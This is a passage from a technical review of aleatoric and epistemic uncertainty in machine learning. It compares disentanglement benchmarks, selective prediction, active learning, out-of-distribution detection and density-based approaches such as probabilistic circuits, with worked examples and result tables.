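Their chatbot example is harder to answer. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe but doesn't mention their age. No amount of training would settle the answer from those words alone, so the uncertainty is aleatory. But the chatbot can reduce it by asking for the user's age, which makes it epistemic. With a table of data, one can reply that adding a column changes the problem. That reply is weaker for a chatbot, whose input is text both before and after the follow-up question. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen,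 who concluded that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should define uncertainty by the decision it informs. In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, an image shows a cat with probability 0.9 and the model assigns that class 0.55. The regret is 0.245 under the Brier score but zero for a user who only needs the most probable class, because the model still picks "cat". Paplhám and colleagues also ranked fourteen methods on one dataset by how well each method's epistemic scores identified regret, and the rankings under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

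There is still a good case for keeping the split. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two words as rough labels, provided that authors say exactly what they mean by them. Once a researcher has fixed the inputs, the loss and the best predictor, the expected loss divides exactly into the loss of that predictor and the regret. Most of the conflicts above arise because people make these choices differently, so they don't show that every choice fails. Wimmer and colleagues found that a model's aleatory estimate often depends on how much it has learned, but the true quantities can still be distinct.

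### High correlations in classifiers

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that gave two separate estimates in practice. For all twelve methods they tested with the entropy decomposition, the rank correlation between the aleatory and epistemic parts was between 0.8 and 0.999. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

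With correlations this high, the two estimates are nearly interchangeable. The aleatory estimate detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic one, and the epistemic estimate predicted disagreement between human annotators about as well as the aleatory one. Kirchhof and colleagues partly explain this by noting that networks tend to give flatter class probabilities on unfamiliar images, which raises the average entropy.

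Christensen and colleagues found a better separation in medical images with four or five annotators each. For most models and tasks, the epistemic estimate was better at detecting unfamiliar scans, and the aleatory estimate was better at predicting where annotators disagreed. But for all models except the ensembles, detection results still depended on how the model represented aleatory uncertainty, which should not have affected them.

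In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong and colleagues prove that valid estimates have to correlate, so a high correlation is not necessarily a fault. They propose testing for orthogonality instead, which means that each estimate should change only with its own source of uncertainty. Adding wrong labels to the training set should raise only the aleatory estimate, and shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic one. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where*, no current method fully achieves orthogonality.

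Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can rise together even when the amount of data is the same. Suppose one coin lands heads in 49 of 98 flips and another in 9 of 98, each with a flat prior. The first coin is noisier, and its epistemic variance is also higher, at 0.0025 against 0.0009. But the mutual information is about 0.007 bits for both coins. Whether the true quantities correlate therefore depends partly on how epistemic uncertainty is measured.

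De Jong and colleagues also show a failure in the opposite direction. They generated a two-class problem with little noise on the left and a lot on the right, and trained a small network with Monte Carlo dropout. On the noisy side, the mutual information was too low. This can happen because the total entropy cannot exceed 1 bit with two classes. If the average entropy is already 0.95 bits, the mutual information is at most 0.05 bits, however little data there was.

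*Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a label-noise test in which the sum of the per-class scores changed less in response to wrong labels than mutual information did, but only in Bayesian networks trained from scratch. With pretrained networks, both scores separated epistemic from aleatory uncertainty much less well, and de Jong and colleagues found the same for pretrained ensembles. Many practitioners start from pretrained networks, so results from small networks trained from scratch probably overstate how well the methods work in practice.

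### Repeated human labels

Paplhám and colleagues compared estimates with a measured regret instead of with each other. In CIFAR-10H, about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If 45 of 50 people say "cat", the benchmark treats 0.9 as the true probability of "cat". With p for these proportions and q for the network's output, the expected logarithmic loss is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

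The entropy H(p) is the true aleatory part and the divergence is the regret.

These two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.87, because networks make most of their errors on images that people also find ambiguous. A method whose two estimates correlate at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H may therefore describe the data correctly. On eight other image datasets, in fields such as microscopy and plankton research, the correlation was at most 0.62. The ImageNet figures could also partly reflect the data, although nobody has measured the true correlation there.

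The human labels are an imperfect standard. Annotators may disagree about a plankton species because some of them don't know it, and the benchmark counts that ignorance as noise in the image. The regret also includes model error from every source, such as poor training or a network that is too small, not only from limited data.

Paplhám and colleagues tested the separation by asking whether having two estimates helps. In one of their examples, people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image, and the network also predicts 50:50, so the aleatory part is 1 bit and the regret is zero. On another image everyone says "cat", but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the aleatory part is zero and the regret is 0.86 bits. A user who wants to avoid errors should reject the ambiguous image before the clear one, while a user who wants to avoid errors that a better model would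 not make should reject only the clear one.

The best rule for any compromise between these aims rejects images with a high weighted sum of the two true quantities. The Pareto gap measures how far a method falls short of these best rules when the tester picks the best weights for the method's two estimates. It is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for random rejection.

The Pig and Treeversity#6 datasets give the clearest test because the total risk and the regret rank their images quite differently. The median gaps were 0.40 and 0.28. Using both estimates reduced the gap by only 4 and 9 percent compared with the better single score, so current methods gained little from having both.

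On most of the other datasets, risk and regret put the images in nearly the same order, so one good score is enough to rank them by both. On CIFAR-10H, for example, the evidential classifier had by far the smallest gap, 0.06 against a median of 0.27, but its second estimate reduced the gap by only 2 percent. This result shows that the classifier ordered the images well, but not that it separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

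### Real inputs with synthetic targets

Real data never reveal which functions remain plausible, so Wizgall and colleagues generated the targets themselves. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and bicycle hire, and replaced the column to be predicted. Each task follows the same steps:

1. Choose a prior over functions: a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees or a small neural network.
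2. Draw one function from that prior and treat it as the truth.
3. Add noise whose variance is a known function of the input, and give the learner a sample of the results.
4. Update the same prior on the same sample and draw 1,000 functions from the posterior.

The posterior is correct by construction because the prior used in the last step is the one that generated the true function. As a check, the 90 percent intervals contained the true function 90 percent of the time.

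The benchmark combines the 13 tables and three priors with four noise patterns and two kinds of coverage, making 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. For coverage, the training inputs come either from the whole range or from all of it except the outermost fifth. The true aleatory uncertainty is the noise variance, and the main epistemic target is the average regret under squared error, including the deployment gap.

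Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatory uncertainty. The best methods on both were VLGP, which fits one Gaussian process to the signal and another to the noise, and a version of SNGP with an output for the noise. The worst on epistemic uncertainty were an evidential network and DEUP, which trains one network to predict another's errors.

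Every method's epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the average regret, so the estimates largely missed the deployment gap. Capturing that gap is hard because a model that could measure its own bias could also correct its prediction.

The ranking depended partly on the choice of prior. Tree-based methods ranked about four places higher when the truth came from the tree prior, but the best three and worst two methods were the same under all three priors.

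### How much coupling is real?

In these tasks, the true posterior variance and the true noise variance had a rank correlation of 0.42. Noisy observations constrain the function less, so regions with more noise also tend to have more epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation from the correlation between a method's estimates. A positive result means the method's two estimates are more strongly correlated than the true variances are.

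| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess, if the target is posterior variance | Excess, if the target is average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

Whether a method's two estimates are too strongly correlated depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. If it is defined as posterior variance, the correlation between SNGP's estimates almost exactly matches the true correlation, and the deep ensemble's is slightly weaker than the true one. If it is defined as average regret, its true correlation with the noise is only 0.14 to 0.31, depending on the method, and every method's estimates are too strongly correlated.

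Low coupling alone does not show that the estimates are accurate. An epistemic estimate made of random numbers would have no correlation with the aleatory one, and its excess coupling would be −0.42. The methods with the least excess coupling were not the ones whose estimates best matched the true values.

The perfect correlation of the evidential trees comes from how the epistemic estimate is calculated. Evidential regression outputs a number ν and divides the aleatory estimate by ν to get the epistemic one. If ν hardly varies between inputs, both estimates rank the inputs in the same order. The training data also don't determine ν. A total variance of 1 can split into 0.5 aleatory and 0.5 epistemic with ν = 1, or into 0.9 aleatory and 0.1 epistemic with ν = 9, and the predictive distribution can be identical in both cases.

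All 312 tasks are regression problems, so neither the method rankings nor the figure of 0.42 should be applied to classifiers. In the benchmark, the noise is a fixed function of the input, and the reference posterior is computed with that function known. In classification, the noise depends on the probability that the model has to learn. For example, a coin's q determines both the forecast and the noise, q(1 − q). Uncertainty about q therefore makes the noise uncertain too, so the true coupling could be quite different. Wizgall and colleagues leave a classification version to future work. For now, the closest equivalent for classifiers is datasets with repeated human labels, which can be used to measure regret but not the spread of plausible functions.

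### Spectral normalisation against ordinary regularisation

SNGP's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with the average regret, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features. Unlike deep kernel learning, SNGP limits how far its layers can stretch distances, but the two methods' output layers also differ. To isolate the effect of this limit, Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other kinds of network through spectral normalisation. As a control, they tuned each network again with strong weight decay, an ordinary form of regularisation. The changes below are relative to the plain networks.

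| Method | Change in epistemic correlation, spectral normalisation | Change, weight decay | Prediction error with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | +0.10 | +0.05 | 48 percent of plain |
| Evidential network | +0.11 | +0.02 | 48 percent of plain |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | 0.00 | 78 percent of plain |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.01 | −0.02 | 83 percent of plain |

The constraint helped methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, but not ensembles or dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions.

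Prediction errors also fell by more than half in the networks that gained most, so better predictions might explain the improvement. To check this, Wizgall and colleagues measured how well each network preserved the relative distances between nearby inputs. Spectral normalisation raised this measure by 0.21 on average, and weight decay by only 0.01. For the two Laplace methods in the study, the networks that preserved distances better followed the posterior variance better, after allowing for changes in accuracy. For the evidential network and DEUP, distance preservation did not explain the gain.

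Without the distance constraint, deeper networks preserved distances less well, and the constraint helped the Laplace methods more as depth increased. But these tests covered networks with at most four residual blocks and tables with 4 to 21 input columns. On images, Postels and colleagues found no reliable benefit from stronger distance constraints. This difference may arise because the distance between two rows of chemical measurements is more meaningful than the distance between two photographs in pixel space.

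### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs can replace comparing with true values. They trained the methods on eleven chemical measurements of white wines, then scored both new white wines and red wines.

The red wines lie far from the white training data, so distance alone separates them. The methods' detection ranking therefore agreed well with their ranking in the main benchmark (rank correlation 0.78). Wizgall and colleagues then selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, about 134 of each, and the correlation fell to 0.28. When the benchmark's target was posterior variance, the same selection reduced the correlation from 0.84 to about zero.

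| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The matched red wines differ from white wines in their combinations of values, such as low sulphur dioxide together with high acidity. In the tasks with a Gaussian process prior, the true posterior variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the matched white wines. The ensemble's estimate was higher for the red wines by a similar factor, while the VLGP and SNGP estimates were only slightly higher or were lower. Within the white wines, however, VLGP and SNGP followed the true variance much more closely than the ensemble did.

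Even a perfect epistemic estimate would have been a weak detector here, because the true posterior variance separated the matched wines with an AUROC of only 0.643, compared with 0.954 for the trained classifier. A method could therefore score higher on detection by being less accurate about epistemic uncertainty. This result comes from a single shift with few matched wines, but Paplhám and colleagues found a similar mismatch in classifiers. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret correlated at 0.18 with their ranking on similar unfamiliar images and at 0.04 with their ranking on very different ones. The correlations were higher on a dataset of faces labelled by age, at 0.64 and 0.47.

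Keeping the two estimates apart did help in the wine test. When Wizgall and colleagues added the aleatory estimate to the epistemic one, most of the neural networks got worse at detecting the full set of red wines. For one Laplace method, the AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.619.

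## Using the estimates to reject, defer or collect data

Total, epistemic and aleatory uncertainty suit different decisions. A model that can abstain should do so when its answer is likely to be wrong for any reason, so this decision should use total uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the right measure for choosing which inputs to label, because more data can reduce it, and for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the training data contains little information about them. More labels of the same kind won't reduce aleatory uncertainty, so when it is high, it is better to take a different measurement or pass the case to a person.

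### Four scans and four responses

Suppose two networks each estimate the probability that an eye is diseased. In the table, aleatory uncertainty above 0.5 bits and epistemic uncertainty above 0.1 bits count as high.

| Scan | Two networks | Aleatory (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.00 | Report the diagnosis |
| Ambiguous | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Order a different test |
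| Unfamiliar | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Refer to a doctor and label similar scans |
| Both | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 | Refer, test again and label similar scans |

The last three scans all have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so the total shows that the model should not answer but not what to do instead.

The credal concept bottleneck model sends ambiguous cases to people, but a doctor who sees only the same ambiguous scan may also be unsure. In such cases, the doctor will help mainly by adding information such as the patient's history. The doctor may be more useful when a scan is unlike the networks' training data, because he or she may recognise it at once.

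### Setting the thresholds

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that a measure used for abstaining should match the loss the user cares about. Rejecting inputs in order of expected loss, highest first, gives the lowest average loss on those that remain, and total uncertainty under a given loss is the model's own estimate of that expected loss. Suppose one input has class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second has higher entropy (1.77 bits against 1), but the first has a higher chance of error (50 percent against 40), so a user who counts errors should reject the first before the second.

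A hospital can use held-out scans with known diagnoses to set the total uncertainty above which the model abstains. It sorts 1,000 of these scans from least to most uncertain and counts the model's errors in that order. If the model makes 16 errors on the first 800 scans and 36 on the first 900, a hospital that tolerates a 2 percent error rate would set the threshold at the total uncertainty of the 800th scan. With only 16 errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.2 percent, so a cautious hospital would set the threshold lower.

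The epistemic threshold is harder to set because the held-out scans are all familiar, so the hospital can use them only to set the rate of false alarms. A threshold at the 95th percentile of their epistemic scores will flag 5 percent of familiar scans, but the hospital can't tell how many unfamiliar ones it will catch.

For the aleatory part, the hospital can compare the cost of a second test with the cost of a misdiagnosis. Suppose the test would settle the diagnosis and a misdiagnosis costs ten times as much. The test is then worth ordering if noise alone gives more than a 10 percent chance of error. This chance is the aleatory part under the zero-one loss. It is 2, 45, 5 and 20 percent for the four scans, so the ambiguous scan and the last one should get the test.

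The hospital should set these thresholds again each time it retrains the model, because retraining on more data can lower the aleatory estimate even if the scans are as noisy as before.

### Rejecting and detecting on ImageNet

*probly* compares 23 methods with a plain network on ImageNet. All start from the same type of image network, and the results are averages over three runs. For selective prediction, the benchmark rejects the images with the highest total uncertainty first and averages accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A classifier with 80 percent accuracy would score 0.80 by rejecting at random and 0.98 by rejecting all its errors first.

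For detection, the benchmark uses each method's epistemic score. The near datasets contain objects that resemble ImageNet classes but belong to none of them. The far datasets contain textures, and plants and animals from a nature-observation website. A selection of the results:

| Method | Selective prediction | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
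| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Relative-likelihood credal sets | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Only six of the 23 methods beat the plain network at selective prediction, and the best, the deep ensemble, improved the score by 0.008. Some of that gain may come from more accurate predictions rather than better ranking, since the score reflects both and averaging several networks usually raises accuracy.

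Ensembles and credal methods were clearly better at far detection. The methods were much closer on near detection, where the deep ensemble beat the plain network by only 0.006 and temperature scaling, which adds no measure of epistemic uncertainty, did slightly better than the ensemble. Evidential methods trailed on all three tests, as their critics would expect. A variant of the relative-likelihood method that needs less computation scored only 0.644 and 0.678 on detection, so using credal sets doesn't guarantee a good result.

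The credal wrapper builds its sets from an ensemble's predictions, so its lead over the deep ensemble probably comes more from how it scores the networks' disagreement than from better networks. On one of the near datasets, the deep ensemble's AUROC varied with the score, from 0.849 with mutual information to 0.787 with the Brier version and 0.780 with the zero-one version. The zero-one score is exactly zero whenever all the networks agree on the top class, which they do for most images, familiar or not. Hofman and colleagues also found mutual information best for detection. For selective prediction, the three measures gave nearly the same results with most methods, so matching the loss to the task seems to matter less in practice than in theory.

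The benchmark recommends a deep ensemble if one method has to serve every purpose, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty if there is only enough computation for one network. The second recommendation suits CIFAR-10, where Deep Deterministic Uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.899 for near detection and 0.935 for far detection, compared with 0.872 and 0.912 for the plain network. It is harder to defend for ImageNet, where the method did much worse than the plain network at near detection.

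### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a program trains on a few labelled examples, gets labels for the unlabelled examples it scores highest, then retrains and repeats. *probly* tested this on a table of measurements of printed letters, a synthetic table with five classes, and CIFAR-10. For the letters and CIFAR-10, the program started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each round. *probly* measured performance by the average test accuracy over the rounds.

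The main competing method was margin sampling, which picks the examples whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. It needs one ordinary network and doesn't separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty.

| Method | Letters | Synthetic table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plain network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
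| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |

On the synthetic table, using epistemic uncertainty to choose which examples to label was much worse than choosing them at random. Total uncertainty did better than epistemic uncertainty but still worse than random choice. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble led mostly because its predictions were better. Even when its examples were chosen at random, it matched the plain network with margin sampling.

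These results don't fit the rule that label requests should follow epistemic uncertainty. The benchmark's explanation is that aleatory uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where extra labels help to place the boundary. But extra labels don't always help where aleatory uncertainty is high. In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, choosing by softmax entropy wasted much of the labelling budget on ambiguous digits. The epistemic estimates may also be poor, in which case a perfect estimate might still choose well.

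Hofman and colleagues found that the zero-one version of epistemic uncertainty was consistently the best for choosing which examples to label. It is above zero only where plausible models disagree about the top class, so using it helps avoid examples whose labels are unlikely to change a prediction. *probly* compared the three versions only for rejection and detection, so its results don't contradict this finding.

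### Images labelled by many people

*probly* also checked whether credal sets contain the true class probabilities, which it took from the distribution of human labels in datasets with several labels per image.

The sets mostly failed the test. On microscope images of mouse bone, with about 15 labels per image, three credal methods built from ten networks produced sets that contained the voting proportions for only 2 to 4 percent of images. The intervals were about 0.12 to 0.16 wide on average. On a small set of MRI scans, the relative-likelihood method's sets contained the proportions for 83 percent of scans, but its intervals were 0.67 wide, which does little to narrow down a probability between 0 and 1.

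The test is somewhat harsh. If all 15 people agree, the benchmark treats the true probability as exactly 1, so a set that stops at 0.99 counts as a miss. Fifteen votes also give only a rough estimate of a probability. But the networks' average predictions were far from the votes, so the sets were probably too narrow as well.

The same data show a gap in conformal prediction, which returns a list of classes guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. With a target of 90 percent, the lists for the mouse-bone images contained the label about 90 percent of the time, but only 74 to 79 percent of the images had lists that covered at least 90 percent of the votes. The guarantee holds on average, so a hospital could meet its target overall and still fall short on the hardest scans.

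### Uncertainty about the label and about the input

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. That uncertainty is about which known label applies, whereas detection requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier may therefore be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one that resembles a known class.

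Uncertainty scores failed in two ways to distinguish familiar images from foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one valid label, and the scores separated these familiar images from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks also classified dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as it gave to real trucks.

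They also tested 14 image networks on three foreign datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. With the highest class probability as the score, the networks accepted an average of 66.5 percent of the foreign images. If a hospital's detector performed at this level and 100 of 10,000 incoming scans were unfamiliar, it would catch about 34 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in 16 would be correct.

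A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did no better than guessing at telling its training data apart from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. It accepted about 95 percent of SNLI sentence pairs. This matters less to a user who only wants correct answers. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model can still label its pairs correctly, and such a user has no reason to reject the pairs it gets right.

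Training on foreign examples helped only partly. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a varied collection of outside images improved detection on most datasets, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of the familiar classes, which the network should have handled.

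Valdenegro-Toro agrees that a detector trained on some foreign datasets will tend to fail on others, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty should be the "premier method" for detection because it directly measures the model's knowledge about a specific prediction. This argument supports using uncertainty to decide whether to trust a label, but it doesn't explain how an uncertainty score could catch the dogs that the network confidently classified as trucks.

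### What unlimited data would settle

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be what identifies foreign inputs, though many researchers would say it alone should serve as the detector. In their thought experiment, a model has unlimited familiar data, so the posterior over its parameters shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty disappears for every input. Foreign inputs would still exist, but epistemic uncertainty could not distinguish them from familiar ones.

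A classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks illustrates the argument. It uses a Laplace approximation for the last-layer weights and keeps the features fixed. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single network.

Whether the uncertainty disappears everywhere depends on the model. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a case with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Data from one small region are enough to identify the right function, which settles the predictions everywhere else. The last-layer classifier is similar, because it has a fixed number of weights and enough varied images will determine them all.

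In a more flexible model, some parameters can remain uncertain even with unlimited data. For example, the weight of the always-black corner pixel keeps its prior distribution however many images there are. Likewise, if the model treats two coins' biases as unrelated, a billion flips of one coin don't reduce the uncertainty about the other.

D'Angelo and Henning's example of a model that stays uncertain away from its data is a Gaussian process whose correlations fall with distance, like the one in SNGP. By the earlier variance formula, a million examples at one point still leave 98 percent of the variance at distance 2. The argument still partly applies to this model, because its functions are so smooth that unlimited data across an interval would, in principle, determine them everywhere. Rougher Gaussian processes stay uncertain outside the interval.

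So the second step of Li and colleagues' argument is not true in general, but this helps detection only if real networks behave like the flexible models. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that they do. They studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference can be exact, and found that with common architectures the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. Their results for networks of ordinary width were consistent with this. Bad approximations of the posterior therefore can't fully explain the mismatch.

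D'Angelo and Henning also point to a conflict between detecting new inputs and predicting well, because prior knowledge that helps a model generalise also reduces its uncertainty on those inputs. For instance, confidence that the overheated component will fail is useful for classification, but it makes the component harder to detect as a new input.

Epistemic uncertainty can also collapse when data are finite. Fellaji and Pennerath saw this in large networks, sometimes even with little training data. The first half of Li and colleagues' objection doesn't depend on the amount of data. The wine test supports it, since even the true posterior variance was a weak detector there.

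### Modelling inputs and labels together

In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando propose adding a third quantity, domain uncertainty, for how plausible the input itself is. Together with the usual prediction, it gives the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

p(x, y | data) = p(x | data) × p(y | x, data)

The first factor covers the domain, and the second contains the epistemic and aleatory parts.

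Aldomà and colleagues argue that disagreement, measured as the mutual information of M equally weighted networks, can't exceed log₂ M bits, or 2.3 bits for five networks, however strange the input is. Real ensembles probably rarely reach this limit. A more serious problem, which they also raise, is that all the networks may extrapolate confidently to the same wrong label and so hardly disagree.

The main experiment used five small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of 80 percent CIFAR-10 photographs and 20 percent house numbers. Images were removed in order of each score, and accuracy was measured on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty did worst. Aleatory uncertainty and the highest class probability did better, and multiplying that probability by the true input density did much better still.

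The last result shows how much a perfect density would help, but nobody knows the true density of a new photograph, so it doesn't show what a real density model can achieve. The networks were also weak, with about 68 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every house number counts as an error, so accuracy on the mixture starts at about 54 percent, and removing the house numbers alone would raise it to 68.

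In another experiment, which gave more support to the usual split, they swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set. The average aleatory estimate rose while the epistemic one stayed nearly constant, as it should. But images with a high aleatory estimate still tended to have a high epistemic one.

Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that input densities are hard to learn for complex data and that the joint probability alone doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. For example, an input with density 0.02 and a label probability of 0.5 has the same joint value, 0.01, as a rarer input with density 0.01 and a label probability of 1. The first may need another test, while the second may only need a check that the input is valid, so a user should keep density and label probability separate.

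### What a circuit could contribute

Aldomà and colleagues suggest hybrid neural networks for this purpose, but a probabilistic circuit already represents the joint distribution and can compute both factors exactly. The burglar alarm circuit with beta distributions on its leaves gives all three quantities. The probability that John calls is 0.196, which is the domain term. Given the call, the variance of "burglary" has an aleatory part of 0.183 and an epistemic part of 0.047. The method can also give a standard deviation for the 0.196, here about 0.10, which shows how well the data determine the domain term.

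This works because the alarm has three uncertain leaves and complete records. With photographs, learning a joint distribution mostly means modelling the image. At Glow's 3.464 bits per value, a CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,600 bits to describe, while its label takes at most 3.3 bits. A circuit trained on the joint probability can therefore raise that probability more by modelling the pixels slightly better than by predicting every label correctly.

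Computing a density exactly also doesn't make it a test for foreign inputs, as the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images showed. Li and colleagues give a simple case in which even the true density is not the best detector. Familiar values follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and foreign values follow one centred at 2, both with unit variance. Flagging values with low density under the correct model gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it ranks values by how far right they lie. This ranking works only because the foreign values are on the right, and if they were centred at −2, its AUROC would be 0.08.

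A low-density cutoff uses no description of the foreign inputs. If a user can supply one, a circuit can include it as another branch of the root and compute the probability that an input is foreign. For example, a user could take the circuit for 100 coin flips in which each coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and add a branch with weight 0.01 for a coin with two heads. After 100 heads, the probability of the two-headed coin is 99.7 percent, although a low-density cutoff would never flag that sequence. But the rigged machine that always produces ten tails followed by ninety heads would still pass, because neither branch describes it.
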